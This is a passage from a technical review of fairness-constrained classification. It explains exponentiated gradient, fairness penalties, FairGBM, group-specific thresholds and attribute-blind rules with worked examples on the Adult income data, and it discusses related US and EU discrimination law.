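Because positive rates are not a convex function of a classifier's weights, Agarwal and colleagues look for a mixture, which is a list of classifiers with a probability for each. For each person, the system draws one classifier according to these probabilities and uses its prediction. The mixture's error and positive rates are therefore weighted averages of its members' rates. If men's positive rate exceeds women's by 10 points in one classifier and 2 points in another, an even mixture has a gap of 6 points. Error and constraints are both linear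 in the probabilities, so the problem is convex and needs no substitute for the positive rate.

The slack limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, not the gap between groups. In Adult, the women's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.675 times the gap, because men make up 67.5% of the data. A slack of 1 point therefore allows a gap of 1.5 points. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on fairness methods, notes that the difference between two groups can be up to twice the chosen bound.

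### A game over the price of unfairness

The next step is to put a price λ_k on each constraint and add the cost of violations to the error:

L = error + Σ λ_k × (violation_k − ε)

This is a Lagrangian, as in the derivation of the best thresholds, but the multipliers now adjust during training. Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a learner, who chooses a classifier to make L small, and a second player, who sets the multipliers to make L large, subject to a cap B on their total. When a classifier violates a constraint, the second player can increase L by raising that constraint's multiplier. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice, and the learner's mixture of classifiers has the lowest error that the constraints allow, apart from a small discrepancy due to the cap.

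Each constraint has a running total θ_k that starts at zero. After each round, the algorithm adds a step size η times the latest classifier's excess violation, then recalculates the prices:

λ_k = B × e^(θ_k) / (1 + Σ_j e^(θ_j))

This update is known as exponentiated gradient, and the whole method usually goes by that name.

With two groups, the four prices combine into one. The men's rate differs from the overall rate by w times the gap and the women's by m times the gap, where m and w are the shares of men and women in the data. The combined price on the gap is therefore:

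λ = w × (price for men too high − price for men too low) + m × (price for women too low − price for women too high)

For a given λ, the learner has to minimise error + λ × gap. Each high prediction adds λ/m to this total for a man and subtracts λ/w for a woman, and each wrong prediction adds 1. For each person, the algorithm compares what a high and a low prediction would add, uses the prediction with the lower value as the training label, and uses the difference as the weight. The learner's step is then ordinary weighted classification.

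### One round with numbers

Suppose B = 2, η = 2 and ε is 1 percentage point. In the first round, all four Lagrange multipliers are 0.4, so they cancel and the algorithm trains an unconstrained model. Suppose this model predicts high income for 25% of men and 8% of women, like the baseline network of Han and colleagues. The overall rate is 19.5%, so the rate for men is 5.5 points above it and the rate for women is 11.5 points below.

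| Constraint | Violation minus slack | θ | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's rate too high | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Men's rate too low | −0.065 | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| Women's rate too high | −0.125 | −0.25 | 0.31 |
| Women's rate too low | 0.105 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The combined penalty weight is 0.325 × 0.09 + 0.675 × 0.18, or about 0.15. A high prediction now adds 0.15/0.675 = 0.22 to the loss for a man and subtracts 0.15/0.325 = 0.46 from the loss for a woman.

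| | Cost of low prediction | Cost of high prediction | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men at $50,000 or less | 0 | 1.22 | Low | 1.22 |
| Men above $50,000 | 1 | 0.22 | High | 0.78 |
| Women at $50,000 or less | 0 | 0.53 | Low | 0.53 |
| Women above $50,000 | 1 | −0.47 | High | 1.47 |

The second round trains a new classifier with these weights. Suppose it predicts high income for 22% of men and 15% of women. The gap is still 7 points, so the combined penalty rises again, to about 0.21. If women's rate overtook men's, the penalty would fall. These weights respond to the gap that remains in the predictions, whereas Kamiran and Calders's weights are fixed.

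The algorithm changes the training labels of low-earning women once the parity penalty exceeds women's share of the data, 0.325. At a penalty of 0.4, a high prediction for a low-earning woman has a loss of 1 − 0.4/0.325 = −0.23, below the zero loss of a low prediction. The algorithm then trains on her as a high earner with a weight of 0.23.

### Why the result is a mixture

The earlier example shows why one classifier may not be enough. Of 100 men and 100 women, 50 men and 10 women work long hours, and a classifier sees only whether someone does. High earners make up 60% of the people who work long hours and 10% of the rest. Predicting high income for those who work long hours gives an error rate of 19% and a gap of 40 points. Predicting low income for everyone gives an error rate of 25% and no gap.

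When the learner minimizes error plus λ times the gap, the first classifier has a loss of 0.19 + 0.4λ and the second 0.25, so the learner switches from the first to the second when λ passes 0.15. No value of λ produces a classifier with a gap of, for example, 10 points, because none exists. Instead, λ moves back and forth around 0.15 and the learner alternates between the two classifiers. Using the first for a quarter of decisions and the second for the rest gives a gap of 10 points and an error rate of 23.5%, compared with 25% for the second alone, which is the only useful single classifier within the limit.

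Under this mixture, someone who works long hours has a 25% chance of a high prediction. Two people with identical attributes can get different decisions, and so can one person who applies twice. The decision is random only for people on whom the classifiers disagree, but these are the people whose outcomes the constraint is meant to change. A rejected applicant could reasonably object that nothing in their application explains the result. An organisation could draw once per person and keep the result, which would prevent repeated attempts but leave the first draw random.

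The mixture also returns a decision instead of a calibrated score. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) points out that this makes it unsuitable for a bank with a fixed number of loans, which needs to rank applicants and accept the best ones. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, for this reason, the method's AUC drops sharply on Alabama data from ACSIncome, a larger successor to Adult built from the 2018 American Community Survey.

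Agarwal and colleagues offer grid search for users who need a single classifier. It trains one classifier for each of a range of fixed penalties on violating the constraint, and lets the user choose among them. For parity with two groups, there is only one penalty to vary. With four groups, parity requires a search in three dimensions and equalised odds a search in six, which they considered too computationally demanding. Grid search also can't find trade-offs that require a mixture of classifiers. In the long-hours example, it could offer only a gap of 40 points or no gap.

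### What the method guarantees

If the algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than ν by changing their choice, then on the training data the mixture's error is at most 2ν above that of the best mixture satisfying the constraints, and the mixture exceeds no constraint by more than (1 + 2ν)/B. New data adds sampling error. For most kinds of classifier, the sampling error in a group's positive rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size, so having four times as many women in the training data would halve the error for women.

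These bounds are loose. Guaranteeing an excess of about 1 point requires B to be about 100. With ν = 0.01, the worst-case number of rounds, 16 × B² × ln 5 / ν², is then about 2.6 billion. In practice, the algorithm measures how far it is from equilibrium after each round and can stop much sooner.

The proof also assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. Logistic regression and boosted trees minimise a smooth loss, so they may not find it. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, prove a version in which the learner's choice may be worse than the best by some amount τ. The final distance from equilibrium then grows by τ. Nobody knows τ for a typical learner on Adult, so a user still has to measure the gap on held-out data.

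The same method works for equal opportunity, equalised odds and other conditions that compare average predictions across fixed groups. It doesn't work for calibration, because calibration concerns the people who received a particular prediction, and that group changes with the classifier.

### Results on Adult

Agarwal and colleagues trained on 75% of the 48,842 rows of Adult and tested on the rest. They used logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, and varied the slack from 0.1 to 10 points. They compared their method with reweighing, massaging and group-specific thresholds. All the classifiers could use sex as an input, since the threshold method needs it. A second experiment used four groups defined by sex and race.

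Across Adult and three other datasets, their method matched or beat the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighing gave efficient trade-offs but often left a substantial parity gap, while massaging's trade-offs were often inefficient. Threshold adjustment reached parity but sometimes made more errors. Grid search sometimes missed the smallest gaps on the training data but did about as well as the full method on the test data. In the paper's charts, error varies much less than the parity gap.

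Boubekraoui and colleagues give figures for the original method in a newer test, using logistic regression and ten-fold cross-validation on 30,940 rows of Adult.

| Constraint | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Equal-opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 18.5 | 14.0 |
| Demographic parity | 81.7% | 1.8 | 26.9 |
| Equalised odds | 82.2% | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| Both | 82.9% | 7.7 | 11.9 |

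The parity constraint removed nine-tenths of the parity gap and lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. Kamiran and Calders's formula gives a loss of about 3.6 points for randomly flipping predictions, assuming women's share of these rows was the same as in the full dataset. Always predicting low income is right for 75.7% of these rows, so the constraint still removed about a quarter of the model's accuracy advantage over that baseline. It also nearly doubled the equal-opportunity gap.

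The last row shows their own extension, which enforces both conditions at once. A useful classifier can't fully satisfy both on Adult, so the extension compromises between them. They also extend the method to tasks with more than two classes by giving each person a cost for every possible prediction. They conclude that this improves fairness without compromising performance, but one of their results contradicts that. On data about crime in US communities, the parity constraint cut the gap from 38.2 to 19.3 points but also lowered accuracy from 47.4% to 34.3%.

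### Adding a penalty to the loss

A simpler approach is to train once on a combined objective:

minimise prediction loss + λ × measure of unfairness

The user sets λ in advance and it stays fixed. The prejudice remover, the penalised logistic regression by Kamishima and colleagues that Zafar and colleagues used as a comparison, measures unfairness by the mutual information between prediction and sex. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, write it as:

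Σ p(ŷ, s) × log [ p(ŷ, s) / (p(ŷ) × p(s)) ]

For each combination of prediction ŷ and sex s, the sum compares how often it occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent. With natural logarithms, the sum is about 0.023 for positive rates of 25% and 8%, and it is zero at exact parity.

Neural networks are often trained with a more direct penalty, the absolute difference between men's and women's average scores. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, this penalty is less sensitive to outliers than the covariance constraint. A small change in t affects the score most when the score is near 0.5, so the penalty acts mainly on borderline cases. But equal average scores don't guarantee equal positive rates, as the prototype example showed.

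Liu and colleagues therefore compare the whole distributions of men's and women's scores. Their penalty uses a kernel that is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

log(average similarity among men) + log(average similarity among women) − 2 × log(average similarity between men and women)

Suppose every man has a score of 0.5, while half the women have a score of 0 and half a score of 1. Both averages are 0.5, so the simpler penalty is zero. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.5, the average similarities are 1 among men, 0.57 among women and 0.61 between the sexes, and the new penalty is 0.43. If the two distributions were identical, the new penalty would be zero and positive rates would be equal at every threshold.

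Liu and colleagues report that their penalty achieves better parity than existing penalties, with competitive accuracy, on four tabular datasets and one image dataset. They also prove that, for normal distributions, their measure is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They call this a tighter bound, but a smaller number for the same difference doesn't make a classifier fairer, so the evidence for the penalty comes from the experiments.

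No penalty of this kind guarantees a particular gap, so the user has to try several values of λ and measure the gap each one produces. The learner must also be able to minimise the combined loss, which usually means training by gradients.

### Constrained boosting

In gradient boosting, each new tree follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which changing people's totals would reduce it fastest. Positive rates provide no useful gradient, so FairGBM, the method of Cruz and colleagues, replaces each person's prediction with log(1 + e^t), which rises smoothly with the total t. Every round then has two steps:

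1. The algorithm fits a tree to reduce the prediction loss plus the current prices times the smooth violations.
2. It raises or lowers each price according to the violation in the actual predictions.

The smooth function has no upper limit, so it has the same weakness as the covariance. But the penalty weights depend on the actual parity gap, so they keep rising if the trees reduce the smooth violation without changing enough predictions.

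The theoretical guarantee again applies to a randomised classifier, which here uses only the first N trees, with N drawn at random for each person. This requires no extra models, because the full sequence contains all the shorter ones. Using every tree gives a deterministic classifier, which performed about as well in the paper's tests but doesn't have the guarantee. The constraint holds only at the threshold used in training, so a user who later changes the threshold may lose the benefit.

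Cruz and colleagues tested FairGBM on ACSIncome with equal opportunity as the constraint, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method enforces parity. FairGBM scored 99.3% on fairness, where 100% means equal treatment, and its accuracy was 81.7%. Ordinary boosting scored 74.6% on fairness, with an accuracy of 81.1%. The researchers chose the ordinary models partly for fairness as well, which explains why the constrained ones could be slightly more accurate.

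A newer boosting method changes the weights instead of the loss. In each round, *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* takes the weights that ordinary boosting would use and finds the closest set that balances the groups. It trains the next tree on the balanced weights but uses the original weights to decide how much that tree counts. This preserves a bound on the training error, though the bound falls more slowly the further apart the two sets of weights are. The balance applies to the training weights, so the predictions are not guaranteed to be balanced. On Adult, exponentiated gradient could reach smaller parity gaps but lost more accuracy.

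### Choosing between them

| Method | Guarantee | Suitable learners | Training needed for one trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | Approximate parity, for the mixture | Any that accept weights | One full training run per round |
| Grid search | None in advance | Any that accept weights | One full run per price tried |
| Penalty in the loss | None in advance | Mostly those trained by gradients | One run per penalty strength tried |
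| FairGBM | Approximate, for the randomised version | Gradient boosting | One run, about twice as long as usual |

Exponentiated gradient is the natural choice for a learner that the user can't modify, if random decisions are acceptable. If they aren't, grid search is the simplest option with two groups. For boosted trees, FairGBM avoids most of the repeated training. In the ACSIncome test, exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as FairGBM.

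All four methods fix the trade-off during training. If a regulator later requires a smaller gap, the user usually has to train again, unless one of the models already tried is suitable. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, propose training only the features in advance and adjusting group-specific thresholds afterwards. Their training moves people's features closer to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier, and they prove that this reduces the accuracy lost when the thresholds move. In their experiments, the method beat ordinary threshold adjustment and was competitive with methods that retrain for each trade-off. However, it requires each person's sex when making a decision.

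## How do group-specific thresholds reach parity, and may a classifier use a person's sex?

Post-processing leaves a trained classifier as it is and changes how its scores turn into decisions. The simplest method uses one threshold for men and another for women. Suppose a classifier gives five men and five women these scores:

- Men: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4
- Women: 0.8, 0.6, 0.45, 0.3, 0.2

With a single threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts four men and two women, a gap of 40 percentage points. With thresholds of 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women, it accepts three of each, which changes only two decisions. The man at 0.6 loses his positive prediction, so the chance that his prediction is right falls from 60% to 40%. The woman at 0.45 gains a positive prediction, and the chance that hers is right falls from 55% to 45%. If the scores are accurate, the expected number of errors among the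 ten people rises by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

Other pairs of thresholds also accept equal numbers of men and women, but with more errors.

| Accepted from each group | Expected errors in ten people | Increase over a single threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.55 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 3.45 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 1.30 |

### Fitting the thresholds

Exact parity requires the same positive rate for men and women. At a rate of 30%, for example, the men's threshold is the score that 30% of men reach, and the women's is the score that 30% of women reach. Fitting the thresholds means comparing different rates and choosing the one with the fewest errors.

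*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes a procedure that also works when the user tolerates some gap. For each woman with a low prediction and each man with a high one, it calculates how much changing the prediction would narrow the gap per unit of accuracy lost, and it changes the predictions with the highest ratios first. In the example, every change narrows the gap by 20 points, so the order depends only on the loss. The woman at 0.45 comes first, with a loss of 0.1, followed by the man at 0.6, with a loss of 0.2. A user who tolerates a gap of 20 points changes only the woman's prediction.

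Changing one prediction doesn't affect anyone else's ratio, so working down the list until the gap is small enough gives the most accurate pair of thresholds. If the scores are accurate, no other kind of rule can be more accurate at the same gap. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved this for exact parity, and Lipton and colleagues extended the result to a tolerated gap. Thresholds can reach parity even when the scores are inaccurate, because positive rates depend only on how many people are above each threshold, but accuracy may then fall more than necessary.

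A threshold can't always produce exactly the positive rate that parity requires, because many people may have the same score. A decision tree, for example, gives the same score to everyone in the same branch. Suppose parity requires accepting 20% of women, but 15% score above 0.4 and another 10% score exactly 0.4. The system then has to accept half of the tied women at random. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) derives the optimal parity rule in this form, with a threshold for each group and random decisions only near it. If scores vary continuously, ties are rare and two fixed thresholds are enough.

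### Thresholds for equalised odds

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) adjusted thresholds to equalise error rates instead of positive rates. They objected that demographic parity allows a decision-maker to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as long as the shares match. To fit the thresholds, their method needs each sampled person's score, sex and label. After that, it needs only a new person's score and sex, so the attributes behind the score can stay secret.

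Equal opportunity requires accepting the same share of true high earners in each group. If scores vary continuously, one fixed threshold per group can always achieve this. Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because the share of low earners wrongly accepted must match too. Each threshold produces one pair of shares, and the pairs available for men may differ from those available for women.

Randomisation makes available more pairs of acceptance rates for high and low earners. Suppose the women's threshold accepts 60% of high-earning women and 10% of low-earning women. The scores are more accurate for men, and one threshold accepts 75% of high-earning men and 12.5% of low-earning men. Applying that threshold to a random 80% of men and rejecting the other 20% gives 60% and 10%, the same rates as for women. In general, Hardt and colleagues use two thresholds for a group, accepting everyone above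 the higher one, rejecting everyone below the lower one, and accepting people in between with a fixed probability.

In this example, equalised odds makes decisions about men worse without improving any decisions about women. The group with the least accurate scores limits how well the system can do for everyone. Hardt and colleagues see this as a useful incentive, because a decision-maker who wants better results has to collect data that improve predictions for that group.

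The method also works if a vendor provides only yes-or-no decisions. It then uses linear programming to find the best probability for each of the four combinations of sex and original decision. But without scores it can't separate borderline cases from clear ones, so it has to flip decisions at random within each combination.

### Changing only uncertain decisions

Reject option classification changes predictions only within an interval around the usual threshold. It is named after classifiers that make no prediction in uncertain cases. In its usual form, it gives women in the interval a positive prediction and men a negative one. In the example, an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the prediction to positive for the woman at 0.45 and to negative for the man at 0.6, so the method again accepts three women and three men.

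This is the same as setting the women's threshold at the bottom of the interval and the men's at the top. If the interval is symmetric around 0.5, both thresholds move equally far, which is inefficient on Adult because the most accurate rule moves the women's threshold 2.08 times as far as the men's. Choosing the two ends of the interval separately avoids the problem.

The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a broader version in which the rule inside the interval can also correct inconsistent decisions about similar people. *CAFP* (2026) notes that reject option methods often need to know a person's group when making the decision, as group-specific thresholds do.

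### A test on eight prediction tasks

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, the tool for fitting group thresholds in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn. The 21 test cases came from eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, income, lending and education, each with two or three standard classifiers.

ThresholdOptimizer reduced the parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points. It increased the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points. Two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data. Counting those data once changes the first result to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which version one keeps.

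Most of ThresholdOptimizer's failures to reduce large gaps came from tiny groups. With several racial groups, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest positive rates, even if one of those rates is based on only a few people. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so the Native American rate could only be 0% or 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, ThresholdOptimizer reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 cases.

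The remaining failure involved a random forest that predicted school performance, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Its gap rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. ThresholdOptimizer had chosen the thresholds using the forest's scores on its training data, which were a poor guide to its scores on new students because the forest had fitted those data perfectly. Choosing the thresholds on held-out data reduced the gap to 0.7 points. This was the only evaluation that compared the sexes, and the dataset contained just 395 students.

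Choosing thresholds on held-out data did not help every model. Narla tried it with logistic regression and gradient boosting on the school data and a medical survey, and in all four cases the gap fell by less than with thresholds chosen on the training data.

The income evaluation used a sample of 100,000 people from the American Community Survey, the source of ACSIncome, but compared racial groups. The table shows the parity gap in points.

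| Model | All groups, before | All groups, after | Groups of 30 or more, before | Groups of 30 or more, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30.1 | 34.8 | 30.1 | 11.4 |
| Random forest | 29.0 | 19.3 | 27.6 | 17.7 |
| Gradient boosting | 30.2 | 37.3 | 30.2 | 7.8 |

One group in the test data had only five people, so changing a single prediction moved its positive rate by 20 points. Among the larger groups, the method clearly narrowed the gap, but no model reached parity. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points.

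Parity doesn't account for all of that loss. The original models used the default threshold, while ThresholdOptimizer chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives high and low earners equal weight regardless of their numbers. In one lending dataset, this change raised gradient boosting's predicted default rate from under 4% of borrowers to about 40%. The predicted rate was almost equal across income groups, but it was twice the real rate.

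The same change may explain some of the harm in near-fair cases. On agricultural loans, gradient boosting's gap between types of business rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points as its predicted default rate rose from about 2%, which leaves little room for a gap, to 16–19%. The other two increases were smaller, at 1.1 and 0.1 points, and all four near-fair cases came from two lending datasets. Narla sensibly recommends checking the original gap before intervening, but there is little evidence that thresholds do harm when the gap is small.

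### Two people with the same score

Group-specific thresholds can give different decisions to two people with the same score. In the first example, a man who scores 0.6 gets a negative prediction and a woman who scores 0.6 gets a positive one, solely because of their sex. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls this a violation of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. It adds that some policy goals, such as widening access to education or jobs, may justify the compromise.

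Kamiran and Calders, like Zafar and colleagues, avoid such decisions by making their classifiers attribute-blind, since using a person's sex to judge them could itself count as discrimination. Zafar and colleagues call this "disparate treatment", a term from American law, and wanted to prevent it as well as unequal outcomes. Attribute-blind classifiers can also be used when an organisation doesn't know an applicant's sex or isn't allowed to ask.

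However, a single threshold doesn't guarantee equal treatment if the score already depends on sex. Suppose a logistic regression subtracts 0.5 from the total t of every woman. A man with a total of 0.2 has a score of 0.55. A woman identical in every other attribute has a total of −0.3 and a score of 0.43. A threshold of 0.5 accepts him and rejects her. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.43 would remove this difference, but it would also treat equal scores differently.

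### Do attribute-blind methods avoid the problem?

Lipton and colleagues argue that methods which use sex only in training still treat men and women differently, through other attributes. If those attributes reveal sex completely, a flexible enough classifier can infer each person's sex, apply the same thresholds as one that receives sex as an input, and make identical decisions. Such methods also give developers an incentive to add attributes that predict sex, even if those attributes don't help predict the outcome.

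When the other attributes reveal sex only partly, the correction helps some men and harms some women. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past hiring had depended only on work experience. The women had 5 years on average and the men 11. The women also tended to have longer hair. Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint almost equalised the hiring rates of men and women by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their job offers because their hair was short, and several less experienced men with long hair gained offers.

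They found the same effect in real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The applications contained only weak clues to applicants' sex. The covariance constraint changed 43 students' predictions from admit to reject, including those of 5 women, whom a lower threshold for women could not have harmed.

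An attribute-blind rule also can't be more accurate than group-specific thresholds at the same positive rates, because those thresholds accept the highest-scoring people in each group. This assumes that the scores are accurate, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that accurate scores can be hard to get from unrepresentative data.

The measured advantage of group-specific thresholds varied widely. In the admissions data, the covariance constraint raised the women's positive rate to at most 77.6% of the men's, and thresholds with the same accuracy raised it to 78.3%. Thresholds could also raise it to almost 100%, with accuracy falling by less than one more point.

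On 32,561 rows of Adult, the unconstrained classifier had 85% accuracy and a ratio of 31%. The constrained classifier also had 85% accuracy, but its ratio was only 29%, the best result the researchers could obtain. Group-specific thresholds raised the ratio to 52.9% at the same accuracy as the constrained classifier. Zafar and colleagues came close to parity on Adult with the same kind of constraint, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of thresholds.

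### The best attribute-blind rule

The odd effects within groups also occur under Menon and Williamson's rule, the most accurate attribute-blind one, so they don't come only from flaws in the covariance constraint. The rule sets each person's threshold according to q, the probability that they are a woman given their other attributes. With Adult's group sizes and a penalty of λ = 0.13 on the parity gap, the threshold is 0.33 for someone with q = 0.9 and 0.57 for someone with q = 0.1.

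If one woman has q = 0.9 and a score of 0.40, and another has q = 0.1 and a score of 0.55, the rule accepts the first and rejects the second. The second woman has the higher score and would have been accepted without the correction. Attribute-aware thresholds at the same λ would accept both, because the women's threshold would be 0.30.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved a similar result for predicting a number, such as a salary. The best attribute-blind prediction that satisfies parity depends on an estimate of the hidden attribute, and in general it changes the ranking of people within a group. They describe this as disparate treatment by indirect means.

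Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, turned the attribute-blind rule into a post-processing method. They train one model to predict the label and another to predict sex, then calculate a bias score for each person:

bias score = (expected part of the gap that changing the prediction would close) / (expected accuracy that it would lose)

The method changes every prediction with a bias score above a cut-off. The two women above have scores of about 13 and 10. At λ = 0.13 the cut-off is 1/0.13, or about 7.7, so both predictions change, one for the better and one for the worse.

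The method sorts the people in a validation set by bias score, tries each score as the cut-off, and keeps the most accurate one that stays within the permitted gap. Users need to know the sex of everyone in the validation set but not of new people, and they can change the permitted gap later without retraining.

Chen and colleagues used 30,000 people from Adult for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,222 for testing, and averaged three runs. They limited the gap to 10, 5 and 1 points. Their charts show an accuracy of about 83% before the correction and roughly 81% to 83% after it across the three limits. The gaps on the test data were below the limits or close to them. At each limit the method tended to be more accurate than the covariance constraint.

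The method needs enough data to estimate both probabilities. On COMPAS, with a validation set of only 1,056 people, the test gaps were often far from the limits, and an attribute-aware method gave better results. On Adult, Chen and colleagues added random noise to both models' probabilities, and accuracy mostly fell by less than 1 point.

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, extended this approach to more than two classes and to attribute-aware and attribute-blind decisions. They proved that the remaining unfairness depends on the calibration of the model that predicts sex. That model's probabilities must be right on average among people who receive similar scores, even if it misclassifies some individuals. Otherwise the correction would be systematically too strong for some people and too weak for others.

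They also point out that post-processing can, in theory, do worse than in-processing if the original model is too simple to give accurate scores. But they note that Cruz and Hardt found post-processing gave better trade-offs on real data.

*CAFP* describes a simpler way to avoid using a person's actual sex. It runs the classifier twice, once with the sensitive attribute set to each value, and averages the two predictions. This removes the attribute's direct effect but leaves its links with occupation, hours and marital status. The method is unlikely to achieve parity on Adult by itself, since deleting the sex column barely changed the gap.

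### Separate classifiers for men and women

Using a person's sex can also improve accuracy, apart from any effect on parity. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compares a single attribute-blind classifier with separate classifiers for each group. Separate classifiers go further than separate thresholds because they can weight the same attribute differently for men and women. The paper measures the error rate of whichever group had the worse predictions, not the gap in positive rates.

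Suppose an attribute always means a positive label for men and a negative one for women, and half of each group has it. A single classifier that sees only this attribute must be wrong about at least half of one group, while separate classifiers for men and women make no errors. If the attribute means the same thing for both groups, separate classifiers gain nothing. Wang and colleagues proved that separate classifiers help most when the groups have similar attributes but different relationships between attributes and labels. If the attributes differ a lot, a flexible classifier that isn't told the group can still learn a suitable rule for each one.

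They tested this on 40 public datasets with at least 8,000 people or objects per group, using logistic regression and decision trees. Splitting made little difference when the best classifiers for the two groups were similar. It helped a lot in the two datasets where the classifiers differed but the attributes were distributed similarly. They simply used the first two-valued column as the sensitive attribute, so the results illustrate the theory but don't show how often splitting matters for sex or race.

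Training separate classifiers for men and women can't make predictions worse for either group if data is unlimited, but it can in practice because each classifier learns from fewer people. On Adult, a classifier for women alone would have 1,669 high earners to learn from, compared with 9,539 for men.

### What the law allows

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, and includes deliberately using a proxy for a protected attribute, as some states once did with literacy tests for voters. Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) warns that computer scientists often equate disparate treatment with using a protected attribute, whereas courts look at the context. A classifier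 that doesn't use protected attributes is therefore not automatically lawful.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cutoff scores, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who ranked applicants with a classifier and set a lower threshold for women would risk breaking this rule. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) uses a single threshold for everyone, on the grounds that group-specific thresholds are unlawful disparate treatment in many regulated fields.

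In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven committed disparate treatment when it discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than black candidates. Before discarding results for this reason, an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all groups before anyone takes it. Lipton and colleagues see a parallel with methods that use the sensitive attribute only in training, since these change the design of the test rather than an individual's result.

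An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority, and the EEOC plans to withdraw the four-fifths guidelines. Disparate impact remains in the Civil Rights Act, so workers can still sue. Employers now face less government pressure to equalise selection rates, but explicitly using sex is as risky as before.

European Union law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) notes that direct discrimination depends on the grounds for a decision, while disparate treatment in the US requires intent. It suggests that algorithms favouring a disadvantaged group would probably be illegal in the US but might be easier to justify in the EU.

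The EU treaties allow positive action for the under-represented sex at work, but the Court of Justice has set limits. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference for equally qualified women as long as the employer also considered each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that required preferring a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better qualified one. A lower threshold for women resembles the rule in *Abrahamsson* if the scores measure qualifications. Outside employment, the Court's *Test-Achats* ruling (2011) ended the use of sex to set individual insurance premiums and benefits.

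These restrictions concern decisions about individuals, and EU law is more permissive about using sensitive data to find and correct bias. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for this purpose when strictly necessary and with certain safeguards.

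## Which methods do best when all are tested under the same conditions?

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce one method and compare it with a few others. Their figures often disagree because researchers prepare Adult in different ways and start from different classifiers. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies earlier papers reported on Adult spanned 17 points, with the lowest at about 68%. By comparison, a good neural network is only about 10 points more accurate than predicting low income for everyone. Several teams have therefore tested many methods themselves, using the same data and the same surrounding code.

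### Accuracy and parity gap on Adult

Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, tested 18 versions of 13 methods on Adult, COMPAS and the German credit data. An appendix adds three more versions, including exponentiated gradient. The pre- and post-processing methods, which need a classifier to work with, all used logistic regression. The Adult figures below are averages over five-fold cross-validation, with 50% of the people for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing.

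The paper gives the ratio of positive rates instead of the parity gap, but the gap follows from its other figures. Recall is the share of true high earners that a classifier finds, and precision is the share of its positive predictions that are right. The correct positive predictions make up recall × base rate of all people, and also precision × positive rate, so:

overall positive rate = recall × base rate / precision

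For plain logistic regression, the overall positive rate is 0.56 × 24.8% / 0.72, or 19%. Combined with the ratio of 0.27, this implies positive rates of about 25% for men and 7% for women, a gap of 18 points. The last two columns of the table come from the same calculation and are approximate.

| Method | Accuracy | Lower positive rate / higher | Overall positive rate | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
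| None | 84% | 0.27 | 19% | 18 |
| Covariance constraint, with a limit on the loss | 82% | 0.74 | 17% | 5 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 80% | 0.90 | 16% | 2 |
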